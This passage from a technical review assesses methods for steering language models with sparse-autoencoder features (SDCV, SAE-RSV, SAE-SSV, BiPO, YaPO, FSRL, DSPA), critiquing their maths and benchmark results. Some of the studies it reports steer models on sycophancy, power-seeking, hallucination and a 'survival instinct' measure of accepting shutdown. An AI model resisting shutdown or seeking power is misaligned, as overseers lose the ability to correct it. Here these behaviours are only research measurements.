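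A second problem is that a sparse code can't contain negative numbers, which are needed to represent the difference between two activations. Mayne and colleagues encoded the positive and negative examples separately and compared the results. Of the features active on either set, 51.2 percent were more active on the negative examples. Across seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features with the largest differences were more active on the negative examples. So about half of what these vectors do is move the model away from certain features, and encoding the vector directly sets those features to zero.

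A negative component can also appear as a positive activation of a different feature. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility examples but not on the positive ones, so the vector should reduce it. But the encoder's output for the vector showed feature 3517 as active, even though that feature was rarely active on either set. This kind of error can easily occur because the two features' directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so a vector pointing exactly away from one has 67 percent of its squared length along the other.

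Mayne and colleagues suggest that each description may be correct for only some texts. Adding the vector may reduce feature 14004 in a text that already activates it, and increase feature 3517 in another text. They did not test this, but if it is true, a steering vector can't be fully interpreted without considering the activations it is added to.

The proposed remedy is to encode each example first and subtract the codes afterwards. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences between codes can be positive or negative. FGAA, DESSIRT and most later methods do this. The drawback is a reconstruction error for both members of each pair.

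### Weddings and blank spaces

Conmy and Nanda (2024) had already encoded prompts separately in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, an informal study at Google DeepMind. They used GPT-2 XL and a wedding vector from earlier work, which is the difference between the activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and on the same sentence with "do not" added. To compare vectors, they measured how many continuations contained wedding words and how much each vector raised the model's loss on ordinary text.

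When Conmy and Nanda replaced both sets of activations with the dictionary's reconstructions before subtracting, the vector became noticeably worse at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. The dictionary had therefore captured most of what made the vector work. Keeping only the features with an obvious meaning, such as those for "weddings" and "constantly", produced a much worse vector. The features left out included some that were active at the end of the negative prompt. Adding back the top three or five of these improved the vector drastically, although Conmy and Nanda could not explain why. The improvement fits the later finding that about half of the large differences are negative.

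Removing noise worked better when its origin was known. The two prompts differ in length, so the original recipe pads the shorter one with spaces, and the vector contained strong features for spaces. Conmy and Nanda projected two of these directions out of the original vector. For a direction $d$ of length one, this means

$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d .$$

The edited vector produced more wedding text for the same increase in loss. This correction doesn't need a good reconstruction, because it leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged. But the evidence comes from a single vector on an old model, and few confounds are as clearly irrelevant as padding.

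Lewis Smith contributed a different solution to the same update. Gradient pursuit keeps the dictionary's decoder directions but discards the encoder, and searches for a small set of weights that reproduces a given vector:

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\lVert v - \sum_f w_f d_f \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ non-zero weights.}$$

An exact solution would take far too long, so the algorithm proceeds greedily:

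1. Calculate the residual $r$, the part of $v$ that the current weights don't reproduce. At first, this is the whole vector.
2. Find the decoder direction with the largest inner product with $r$, and add its feature to the active set.
3. Change the weight of every active feature in proportion to $g_f = d_f \cdot r$. If $c = \sum_f g_f d_f$ is the resulting change in the reconstruction, the best step size is $(c \cdot r)/(c \cdot c)$.
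4. Set any negative weights to zero, and repeat until there have been $n$ rounds.

This procedure has no bias term, so it avoids the false features that appeared for the zero vector. However, step 4 still excludes negative weights. Smith added this restriction to match how sparse autoencoders work, but it can be dropped by choosing features by the absolute size of the inner product. Even then, opposed features such as 14004 and 3517 allow several similar decompositions of the same vector, which Mayne and colleagues consider the more fundamental difficulty.

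Smith found that gradient pursuit on the activations of small models preserved more of the models' performance than the encoder did with the same number of features. Both methods identified the same strongly active features, but their weights for weakly active features were barely correlated. A closer reconstruction is not necessarily more faithful, since the search may choose features that the model does not use. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* mentions some success with gradient pursuit on simple tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt.

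### Amplifying the features that separate the examples

SDCV, by Zhao and colleagues, corrects the examples' activations before computing a steering vector from them:

1. Encode the activation $x$ of every example to get its sparse code $z$, and store the reconstruction error $e$.
2. Score each feature by how well it separates the two sets.
3. In every code, multiply the activations of the $k$ highest-scoring features by a factor $m$, and leave the others alone.
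4. Decode the edited codes and add the stored errors back.
5. Compute a mean-difference vector, or train a linear probe, on the new activations.

Morise, whose study uses SDCV as a baseline, writes the score as

$$s_f = \frac{|\bar{z}_f^{+} - \bar{z}_f^{-}|}{V_f^{+} + V_f^{-}},$$

where $V_f^{+}$ and $V_f^{-}$ are the variances of the feature's activation in the positive and negative sets. The absolute value means that features typical of the negative examples can also be selected.

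In the published abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe the method as keeping the most discriminative features and separating the concept from the noise. A short calculation gives a different picture. Let $S$ be the set of selected features. The decoder is linear, and adding back the error restores whatever the dictionary missed, so each edited activation is

$$\tilde{x} = x + (m-1)\sum_{f \in S} z_f d_f .$$

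Averaging over both sets of examples and subtracting gives

$$\tilde{v} = v + (m-1)\sum_{f \in S} \Delta_f\, d_f, \qquad \Delta_f = \bar{z}_f^{+} - \bar{z}_f^{-} .$$

SDCV keeps all of the mean-difference vector $v$, including its confounds and its difference in reconstruction errors, and only adds more of the selected features. Once the new vector is rescaled to its usual length, the rest of $v$ makes up a smaller part of it.

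Suppose a mean-difference vector consists of 2 units of anger and 1.5 units of exclamation marks, along perpendicular directions. If the score selects only anger and $m = 10$, the new vector has 20 units of anger and still 1.5 units of exclamation marks. The unwanted component falls from 0.75 to 0.075 times the size of the wanted one. Scaled to length one, the vector changes from $(0.8, 0.6)$ to about $(0.997, 0.075)$, which in practice is almost as good as deleting the exclamation marks.

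The result is very different if the score selects the wrong features. If it selects both, they grow to 20 and 15 units, and the vector's direction doesn't change. If it selects only exclamation marks, they end up 7.5 times as large as anger. The score doesn't measure which feature the user wants, and both separate the sets well when the angry texts reliably contain exclamation marks. SDCV can therefore weaken differences that are inconsistent across examples, but it may amplify a consistent confound such as the cooking topic in the first section's example.

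Dividing by the variance also favours features whose activations are small. Consider a feature that is never active on negative examples and has the activation $c$ on a share $p$ of the positive ones. Its score is

$$s_f = \frac{pc}{c^2 p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{c\,(1-p)} .$$

An anger feature that activates at 10 on 80 percent of the positive examples scores 0.5, while an exclamation-mark feature that activates at 2 on the same share scores 2.5. The exclamation-mark feature ranks higher even though it is only as reliable as the anger feature and contributes less to the vector. Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid this dependence on scale.

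When the factor $m$ is 1, the method returns the ordinary mean-difference vector. As $m$ grows, the result approaches the sum of the selected features alone, weighted by their differences, which is the same as keeping only those features' code differences and decoding them. An intermediate value keeps a little of any part of the behaviour that the selection misses or that lies in the reconstruction error.

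Zhao and colleagues applied SDCV to mean-difference vectors and linear probes for six concepts. They report that it raised success rates by 4 to 16 percent and that the answers stayed on topic. But SDCV has two settings, $k$ and $m$, that the plain vector lacks. Anyone who tries several combinations and keeps the best will sometimes beat the plain vector by luck, so a small gain is convincing only if they chose the combination using prompts that weren't in the test. Morise's test with seven types of question included SDCV but no plain mean-difference vector, so it doesn't show how much the amplification contributes.

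### Subtracting features by their descriptions

A confound that separates the examples perfectly will pass any statistical test of relevance. A person who reads "punctuation marks and formatting symbols" can tell at once that the feature has nothing to do with hallucination. In September 2025, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, proposed to use this kind of judgement to correct vectors made from few examples. Their method, SAE-RSV, works as follows:

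1. Compute an ordinary mean-difference vector $v$ from the labelled pairs.
2. Encode the examples, subtract the average codes, and list every feature that is more active on the positive examples.
3. Give each feature's description to GPT-4o-mini, which decides whether the feature is relevant to the behaviour.
4. Combine the decoder directions of the irrelevant features into a noise vector, weighting each by its average activation on the positive examples.
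5. Search the rest of the dictionary for features whose descriptions resemble those of the relevant features more than those of the irrelevant ones. Let GPT-4o-mini check the best candidates, and average the decoder directions of those it accepts.

The final vector combines the three parts:

$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}} .$$

Step 5, unlike SDCV, addresses the problem that some relevant features may never become active when there are few examples. Reweighting cannot recover a feature that is missing from the data.

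Wang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a dictionary of about 65,000 features at layer 25. They had 50 multiple-choice pairs for each of five behaviours and tested on 50 open-ended questions. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers. The behaviour called "myopic reward" is a preference for immediate over long-term gains. The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because success means the model accepts being switched off or modified.

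| Method | Sycophancy | Corrigibility | Hallucination | Myopic reward | Survival instinct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 88% | 2% | 24% | 72% | 37.6% |
| LoRA finetuning | 10% | 94% | 10% | 38% | 80% | 46.4% |
| Mean-difference vector | 20% | 86% | 10% | 34% | 78% | 45.6% |
| With subtraction only | 24% | 90% | 12% | 38% | 82% | 49.2% |
| With addition only | 30% | 94% | 16% | 40% | 84% | 52.8% |
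| SAE-RSV | 34% | 98% | 18% | 44% | 88% | 56.4% |

Principal component analysis, linear probes and an earlier method that selects dictionary features by their activation each averaged 39 to 41 percent, little better than no steering.

SAE-RSV scores highest on all five behaviours. Subtracting the noise vector raises the average by 3.6 points, or nine more successes in 250 answers. Adding the missing features raises it by 7.2 points, or 18 more successes. The full method's improvement is exactly the sum of these two gains. On this evidence, adding the missing features mattered more than removing noise.

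The improvement did not come with much more repetition. Wang and colleagues scored the variety of two- and three-word sequences, with lower scores meaning more repetitive text. The average score was 7.13 for mean-difference vectors and 7.12 for SAE-RSV. Subtraction alone lowered it to 7.02, and addition alone raised it to 7.24. The score can't detect fluent answers that ignore the question, a common failure in AxBench.

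Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of data for sycophancy, and found that SAE-RSV with ten examples matched a mean-difference vector made from 1,000. This is the best argument for using descriptions, since they provide knowledge that would otherwise require many more examples.

### How strong the comparison is

SAE-RSV's advantage over finetuning is less impressive than it looks because Wang and colleagues finetuned the model on multiple-choice answers but tested it with open-ended questions. The finetuned model tended to keep answering in the multiple-choice format, and on survival instinct its text variety fell from 7.38 to 4.36. Finetuning on written answers would have been a fairer test. The only prompting baseline was a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the results don't show whether SAE-RSV works better than asking the model for the behaviour.

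Wang and colleagues tuned the three strengths and the number of candidate features for each behaviour, which may have inflated the scores. For corrigibility, they report results for 25 combinations, with success ranging from 86 to 98 percent and a median of 90 percent. The 98 percent in the main results is the best of the 25. The median setting produced only one more successful answer than no steering, and two more than the mean-difference vector. Finding good settings for a new behaviour would require extra labelled questions, which reduces the saving in data.

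The prompt format may also account for some of the gain. When collecting activations, Wang and colleagues put the chosen answer in the user's message, while the original CAA recipe puts it in the model's reply. They found that their format steers much better, and they present the other as the CAA format. If the baseline vector used the CAA format, the two methods started from different vectors.

The method also has a flaw in how it weights the noise. Suppose the only irrelevant features are one for punctuation and one for numbers. The punctuation feature has an average activation of 10 on the positive examples and 9.9 on the negative ones, and the numbers feature has averages of 1 and 0. In the mean-difference vector, punctuation has a weight of only 0.1 and numbers a weight of 1. But the noise vector uses only the activations on the positive examples, rescaled to sum to one, so it gives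 punctuation a weight of 0.91 and numbers a weight of 0.09.

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha_2$ to twice $\alpha_1$ for every behaviour. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the result is

$$\text{punctuation: } 0.1 - 2 \times 0.91 = -1.72, \qquad \text{numbers: } 1 - 2 \times 0.09 = 0.82 .$$

Most of the unwanted push towards numbers remains, and a new, stronger push away from punctuation appears. With about a hundred irrelevant features, the effect is more spread out, but the mismatch is the same. Weighting each feature by its difference $\Delta_f$ would cancel exactly what it contributes to the vector. The method also examines only features that are more active on positive examples. Judging by the results of Mayne and colleagues, this leaves out about half of the large differences.

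### Whether the descriptions can bear the weight

On average, GPT-4o-mini classified 104 features per behaviour as irrelevant and fewer than eight as relevant. For hallucination, it classified only two features as relevant, so the search for missing ones depended on how closely other features' descriptions resembled those two. The procedure relies heavily on short descriptions that mostly summarise the text on which a feature is active.

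Such descriptions often fail to predict what a feature does when amplified. The tourism feature discussed earlier, for example, promotes place names. The features selected for hallucination include ones for "misinformation or incorrect beliefs" and "disbelief or contradiction". Amplifying a feature that is active when a text discusses false claims could make the model discuss false claims rather than make them. For survival instinct, GPT-4o-mini accepted a feature for "uncertainty about survival", although the aim was to make the model comfortable with being switched off.

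Features that sound irrelevant may also matter. For example, the features that Morise's method selected to defend against jailbreaks include polite phrases. SAE-RSV subtracts a feature for conversation and expressions of gratitude from its myopic reward vector, and a similar one for sycophancy. Politeness could well play a part in sycophancy, but a yes-or-no question about a feature's description can't capture a partial or indirect connection.

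Wang, Hu and colleagues found a weak link between interpretability and steering, so a good description of what activates a feature would not be enough to show whether the feature is useful for steering. Conmy and Nanda's wedding vector also became much worse when they kept only the features that made sense to them.

SAE-RSV is less exposed to such errors than that experiment was, because it keeps the mean-difference vector and only adjusts it. A wrongly subtracted feature weakens the vector but doesn't necessarily ruin it. Still, the study has no control to show how much the descriptions contribute. Such a control could subtract and add the same numbers of randomly chosen features, with the same weights. If success still rose, the gain would come from having two more strengths to tune.

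### A dictionary trained on differences

Another option is to describe each direction by its effect on the model's output. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) do this for a dictionary they train themselves. They pair each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtract, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 16 features, four of which are active on average. They then steer with each decoder direction and have a language model describe the effect by comparing the steered answers with unsteered ones.

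Training the autoencoder on differences avoids both problems with encoding a finished vector. Differences are no longer unusual inputs for the encoder. Its codes still can't be negative, but a decoder direction learned from differences can itself point away from a concept.

Hiramatsu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, at two layers of each. In one contrast, they compared answers to medical research questions with answers to general instructions. The mean-difference vector mixed several themes, such as cell biology, clinical treatment and research studies, and the small dictionary gave separate directions for many of them. A user who wants clinical language without cell biology can therefore choose only the clinical direction.

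A language model named the main concept that steering had introduced in each of 128 answers, and the average similarity between these concepts measured how consistent the directions were. It was between 0.14 and 0.21 for the mean-difference vectors and between 0.33 and 0.46 for the dictionary's directions. However, the comparison included only the two to four directions, out of 16, that had passed a filter for relevance, distinctness and agreement with their descriptions. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen difference vectors also raised consistency, though usually by less. So part of the improvement came from the filter and part from the dictionary.

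When Hiramatsu and colleagues projected an unwanted direction out of a mean-difference vector from a second contrast, the model's behaviour changed as predicted at the earlier layers, but it changed only slightly or not measurably at the later ones. The method also needs far more data than SAE-RSV. Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 prompts with responses from each side of a contrast, and the resulting dictionary is useful only for that contrast.

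## What is gained by training the steering vector inside the dictionary's space?

The methods described so far calculate a steering vector from averages over examples or, in Morise's case, from a formula based on the dictionary's weights. Researchers can also use gradient descent to train the vector until the steered model is more likely to produce the wanted text. The sparse versions of this approach adjust weights on dictionary features instead of coordinates of the raw activation. The resulting vectors beat plain mean-difference vectors in most of their developers' tests, but much of the improvement may come from the training rather than the dictionary. In the closest comparison with a vector trained in ordinary activation space, the sparse vector did much better on multiple-choice questions with a small model, about equally well on written answers, and no better overall with a larger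 model.

### What a linear decoder rules out

Suppose a method adds a fixed list of weights $v$, one for each dictionary feature, to the sparse code $z$, then decodes the result and restores the reconstruction error. As with clamping, the linear decoder makes the original code cancel out, which leaves

$$x' = x + vW_{\text{dec}} .$$

This is ordinary steering with the vector $vW_{\text{dec}}$, which a user could compute once and add to every token without running the dictionary. The dictionary also doesn't make new vectors available. The smaller Gemma 2 has about 2,300 dimensions in its residual stream, and 16,384 decoder directions are normally enough to express any vector in that space in infinitely many ways. Restricting $v$ to a few features reduces the set of steering vectors it can produce.

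If training in the dictionary's space improves steering, there must be another reason. Gradient descent may find a good vector more easily in the dictionary's coordinates. Restricting the vector to a few features may keep it from picking up accidental properties of the training examples. Or the intervention may depend on the input in a way that no fixed vector can match.

A method becomes input-dependent as soon as it applies a non-linear function after the addition. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so keeps the edited code free of values that the encoder could never produce. The steered activation is then

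$$x' = x + \sum_f \max(v_f, -z_f)\, d_f .$$

Suppose $v$ gives formal language a weight of 2 and slang a weight of −5. In a text where slang has an activation of 3, the method adds 2 units of formality and removes all 3 units of slang. In a text without slang, it only adds the 2 units of formality, whereas the equivalent dense vector would still subtract 5 units of slang. ReLU therefore limits suppression to the activation already present, while amplification adds the same amount at every token.

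### SAE-SSV

He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, select a small set of features with labelled examples and then train a vector on them:

1. Encode the examples and rank features by how much their activation varies between the two classes compared with how much it varies within them. Keep the top 128.
2. Train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the data, using only these features, and average their weights. Keep the smallest number of top-weighted features that separates the classes best.
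3. Set $v$ to the difference between the classes' average codes on these features, rescaled to length one.
4. Add $v$ to the codes of negative examples and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z + v - \mu^{+}\rVert^2 - \lVert z + v - \mu^{-}\rVert^2 + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.01\,\lVert v \rVert_1 .$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average codes of the positive and negative examples. The first two terms pull the steered code towards $\mu^{+}$ and away from $\mu^{-}$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is a language-modelling loss that penalises poor text, and the last term pushes the steering vector towards sparsity.

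He and colleagues tested the method on three base models, Llama 3.1 8B and both sizes of Gemma 2. They steered the models from negative to positive film reviews, from left-leaning to right-leaning politics, and from true to false statements. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each text showed the target attribute. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models. Inference-time intervention is an earlier method that adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads.

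| Task | Mean-difference vector | Inference-time intervention | SAE-SSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.5% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Politics | 42.8% | 40.4% | 58.9% |
| Truthfulness | 24.4% | 25.0% | 31.0% |

SAE-SSV scored highest for every model and task. Two baselines built on principal components averaged between 12 and 30 percent. On sentiment and politics, a measure of lexical diversity rose slightly with SAE-SSV but fell with every baseline. On truthfulness, it fell with all methods, though least with SAE-SSV.

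No baseline used gradient descent on the same loss without the dictionary, so the results can't show what the dictionary contributed. The loss itself suggests that it contributed less than the training did. In the first two terms, the squares of $v$ cancel, which leaves

$$\lVert z+v-\mu^{+}\rVert^2 - \lVert z+v-\mu^{-}\rVert^2 = -2\,v\cdot(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}) + \text{constant}.$$

The vector $v$ starts as the difference of class centres, and gradient descent on this expression pushes it further in that direction at every step. These terms lengthen the vector without limit but don't improve its direction, and the sparsity penalty is probably too weak to stop this growth. Anything useful that training adds beyond a mean difference on selected features must come from the language-modelling loss.

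An ablation for sentiment on Llama fits this reading:

| Version | Successful | Disordered text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Starting vector, no training | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Trained without the language-modelling loss | 28.6% | 43.3% |
| Full method | 63.2% | 13.3% |

The result without the language-modelling loss looks like the effect of a vector that is too strong. The starting vector may have done poorly because it was too weak. It has length 1, while the trained vector's ten largest weights alone give that vector a length of more than 9. Unless the starting vector was used with a much higher steering strength, the ablation compares weak steering with strong steering. A language-modelling loss can also improve a dense vector, as with ReFT-r1 in AxBench.

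The vectors caused more disordered text on new data. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, steering raised the success rate from 20.2 to 37.8 percent, but the share of disordered texts also rose, from 16.7 to 28.7 percent. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, false answers rose from 32.4 to 48.9 percent and disordered answers from 9.8 to 41.3 percent.

Some of the selected features are obviously related to their task. The largest weight for sentiment on Llama, −6.76, belongs to a feature for negative opinions about film characters. Others look accidental, such as features for legal injunctions in the sentiment vector and dental health in the truthfulness vector. Even a plausible feature can change the text's topic instead of its attitude. Given a sentence in favour of progressive taxation, the politically steered model wrote that a conservative politician had filed a bill to abolish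 Arizona's income tax. He et al. present this as successful steering, but the text describes a conservative position without arguing for it.

### BiPO, the dense forerunner

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* with a failure of mean-difference vectors. They gave Llama 2 a multiple-choice question about a buried gold deposit that two people could secretly keep, appended the answer "(A)", which stands for keeping it, and added a wealth-seeking vector made from such questions. Llama 2 still went on to recommend honesty. They concluded that the activation at an answer letter may not represent what the model will write.

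Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector on complete responses. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to finetune a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each training example has a question $q$, a response $r_T$ that shows the target behaviour, and a response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. Let $\pi(r \mid q, v)$ be the probability that the model assigns to a response when $v$ is added to its activations. The vector's effect on the preference between the two responses is

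$$m(v) = \log\frac{\pi(r_T \mid q, v)}{\pi(r_T \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(r_O \mid q, v)}{\pi(r_O \mid q)} .$$

At each step, the algorithm chooses $s$ at random as $+1$ or $-1$, and adjusts $v$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s\,\beta\, m(s v)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. When $s = 1$, training makes the target response more likely relative to its opposite. When $s = -1$, it subtracts the vector and does the reverse. The finished vector should therefore work in both directions, for example to make a model more or less power-seeking. Before training, $v$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

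*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that BiPO's objective keeps the probability of the preferred response near its original value, and suggests that BiPO may therefore fail at drastic changes, such as making a model identify as the Golden Gate Bridge. It also cites evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. However, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO to train vectors for relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama 3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Related sparse methods have been tested only on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

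### YaPO against BiPO

*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) keeps BiPO's objective but adds the vector between the encoder and the decoder of a Gemma Scope dictionary, then applies ReLU and restores the reconstruction error. The paper describes the method as reference-free, although its loss, like BiPO's, divides by the probabilities of the unsteered model. The vector's coordinates are dictionary features, but the loss has no sparsity penalty to push most of them to zero. The only source of sparsity is that features which never become active on the training texts receive no gradient.

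They trained both kinds of vector on a new dataset about everyday customs, such as desserts, greetings and commuting, in 15 countries or regions and five languages. Half of the 45,354 questions mention the country, and in the other half the model has to infer it from dialect and context. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reference answers. The table shows results for both kinds of question. Results for the smaller Gemma 2 are averaged over languages, but they tested the larger model only in Arabic. "Sparse contrast" refers to Sparse Activation Steering, which averages sparse codes without training.

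| Test | No steering | Mean difference | Sparse contrast | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, multiple choice | 27.0% | 39.1% | 37.7% | 30.4% | 42.6% |
| 2B, written answers (out of 10) | 4.97 | 2.64 | 5.01 | 5.24 | 5.27 |
| 9B, multiple choice, Arabic | 24.1% | 24.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 25.6% |
| 9B, written answers, Arabic | 5.22 | 3.76 | 5.94 | 5.60 | 5.67 |

On multiple-choice questions with the smaller model, YaPO scores higher than BiPO in all five languages. Its lead averages 12 percentage points, ranging from 2.5 in Arabic to 24.5 in Hindi. On written answers, their average scores are almost identical. BiPO does better in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and YaPO does better in Arabic and Hindi. In English, YaPO's written answers score slightly lower than the unsteered model's, at 6.39 compared with 6.55.

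With the larger model, BiPO is slightly ahead on multiple choice, and the untrained sparse vector gives the best written answers. Bounhar and colleagues tuned the strength of the untrained vectors but lacked the computing power to do the same for BiPO and YaPO. The test was in Arabic, the language in which YaPO had its smallest multiple-choice lead on the smaller model, so it gives little evidence of whether YaPO's larger leads would hold on the larger model.

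During training, YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 in fewer than 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600 and its accuracy fluctuated more. Bounhar and colleagues attribute the difference to disentangled features, which they believe provide cleaner gradients. Their optimiser, AdamW, may be a simpler explanation. It moves each adjustable number by roughly the learning rate at every step, even if that number's gradient is small. BiPO has about 2,300 such numbers and YaPO about 65,000. If all of them moved, and the decoder directions were spread evenly, each step would move YaPO's decoded vector about 28 times as far towards a lower loss. The real factor must be smaller, since many features receive no gradient at first, but it could still be large.

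Bounhar and colleagues list a single learning rate. If BiPO used it too, the dense vector may have trained too slowly. BiPO's multiple-choice score supports this explanation, since it was almost nine points lower than that of the mean-difference vector, which needs no training. Both vectors lie in the same space, so a well-trained dense vector should have been able to match the mean-difference score. A dense run with its own tuned learning rate would show how much of YaPO's lead remains.

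The ReLU may also have helped. In BiPO, a single vector has to work both when added and when subtracted. In YaPO, a feature with a positive weight has most of its effect when $s = 1$, because subtracting the weight changes nothing where the feature is inactive. For the same reason, a feature with a negative weight has most of its effect when $s = -1$. YaPO can therefore learn something close to two separate vectors, one for each direction, instead of a compromise between them. To test whether the ReLU also matters after training, one could decode the trained weights into a single dense vector, add it at every token, and repeat the evaluation. If the scores stayed the same, the dictionary would have helped only in finding the vector.

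The multiple-choice scores also call for caution because the unsteered small model did no better than guessing in Portuguese and Arabic. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting how the model chooses among options, as may have happened in Wang and Koehn's experiments with language features. This would help explain why a 12-point lead on multiple choice becomes a tie on written answers. The contrast is even clearer for the mean-difference vector, which raised multiple-choice accuracy by 12 points but almost halved the score for written answers.

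The two trained methods, YaPO and BiPO, tolerated higher steering strengths than the untrained ones. With the smaller model, accuracy often collapsed for the mean-difference and sparse contrast vectors at strengths above 0.5, while YaPO sometimes did best at 1.5 or 2. BiPO doesn't use the dictionary and was similarly robust, so this advantage seems to come from training.

None of the methods reduced general knowledge much. The smaller model scored 57.58 percent on MMLU without steering, between 57.4 and 57.7 percent with BiPO, and between 57.0 and 57.4 percent with YaPO. On the four behaviours that Cao and colleagues studied, including hallucination and power-seeking, judges rated the answers from 1 to 4. YaPO averaged 1.76 and BiPO 1.68, but the mean-difference vector scored higher than both, at 1.90. With the larger model, BiPO and YaPO tied at 1.43.

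### What an adapter learned from preferences

Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), by Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, replaces the fixed vector with an adapter, a small network that chooses new feature weights at every token. It computes $u = xW_a + b_a$ from the activation and sets

$$v_f(x) = \operatorname{sign}(u_f)\,\max(|u_f| - \tau_f,\, 0),$$

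so that small values leave a feature alone, while larger ones amplify or suppress it. For the smaller Gemma 2, the matrix $W_a$ contains about 150 million numbers, far more than any single steering vector.

Despite its name, the method learns from a fixed dataset of preferred and rejected responses. Ferrao and colleagues used the UltraFeedback dataset and SimPO, a loss that rewards the model for assigning higher probability per token to preferred responses. They intended the adapter mainly as a diagnostic tool. Ordinary preference training changes weights throughout the model, whereas the adapter can change only features that have descriptions, so researchers can inspect what it has learned.

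DeepSeek V3 classified the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned topics such as honesty, safety and ethics, while "style" features concerned things such as punctuation, lists and code formatting. The share of alignment features was lower among the features the adapter used than among those active in the unmodified model, by 44 percent for the smaller model and 54 percent for the larger one. The share of style features was higher, by 155 and 256 percent respectively.

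Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time, which showed that training had lowered the preference loss largely by changing how responses were presented. In the smaller model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 2.63 without the changes to alignment features and to 5.12 without the changes to style features. In the larger model, it rose from 2.46 to 2.67 and 3.21, respectively. Per feature, the rise was about 37 times as large for style as for alignment in the smaller model and between five and six times as large in the larger one. These ratios would still be about 22 and 3 if none of the features that the classifier had wrongly included affected the loss.

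It is less certain that ordinary preference training works the same way. The adapter reached a low loss but ruined the model's writing. The larger Gemma's win rate fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with those of a reference model. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 75.7 percent to zero, while a fully finetuned version reached 77.8 percent. Asked about actors who began on Broadway, the smaller steered model wrote a list without spaces between words. The fully finetuned larger model evidently found a different solution to much the same problem, and Ferrao and colleagues did not measure how much that solution relied on style.

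Training new adapters without access to style features recovered some quality. The larger model's win rate rose to 5.6 percent and its mathematics score to 18.6 percent, though the smaller model's mathematics score fell from 7.1 to 2.0 percent. On TruthfulQA, the smaller model improved from 56.1 to 60.1 percent and the larger one by less than a point. Style features therefore caused part of the damage, but most of it remained without them.

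Ferrao and colleagues argue that a fixed vector has too little capacity for general preferences. On the smaller model, fixed vectors lowered the loss from 6.99 to 5.64 in activation space and 5.39 in the dictionary's space, while the adapter lowered it to 2.58. But the fixed vectors were untrained mean differences, so the comparison combines the effects of training, input-dependence and far more parameters. A fixed vector trained on the same loss would isolate the effect of training, and a dense adapter would show what the dictionary adds. Their own analysis gives no reason to expect the dictionary to add power, since they show that, for small changes in the input, the adapter's corrections are a restricted form of the weight changes that LoRA can make.

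An earlier version of the adapter had no ReLU after the addition. It reached almost the same preference loss, 2.60, and kept a mathematics score of 44.1 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for the final version. It also changed 360 features per token instead of 95. The two versions used different dictionaries as well, so the experiment can't show whether the ReLU caused the lower mathematics score.

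### Suppressing only what is active

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, make steering depend on the input without training by gradient descent. They use one dictionary in an early layer to describe the prompt and another in a late layer to change the answer. For each prompt feature $i$ and answer feature $j$, they calculate

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\left[\rho_j(\text{preferred}_k) - \rho_j(\text{rejected}_k)\right],$$

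where $g_i$ is 1 if the prompt feature is unusually common in prompt $x_k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_j$ is the share of a response's tokens on which the answer feature is active. For a new prompt, the method takes the 32 most common prompt features, adds up their rows of $A$, and picks the 16 answer features most typical of rejected responses. It weakens these features only on tokens where they are active, and never below zero. This is exactly the kind of change that no fixed dense vector can reproduce.

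MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates answers in short conversations from 1 to 10, gave the following scores:

| Model | No steering | Fixed set of features | Fixed dense direction | DSPA | DPO finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 3.49 | 4.32 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 4.33 | 4.36 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.12 | 3.24 | 4.48 | 4.86 | 5.52 |

On AlpacaEval, the method improved two of the models but slightly worsened the larger Gemma, for which a simple prompt worked best. The method needs little data. Trained on 250 preference pairs instead of about 61,000, it still improved the MT-Bench scores of all three models, though only marginally for the smaller Gemma.

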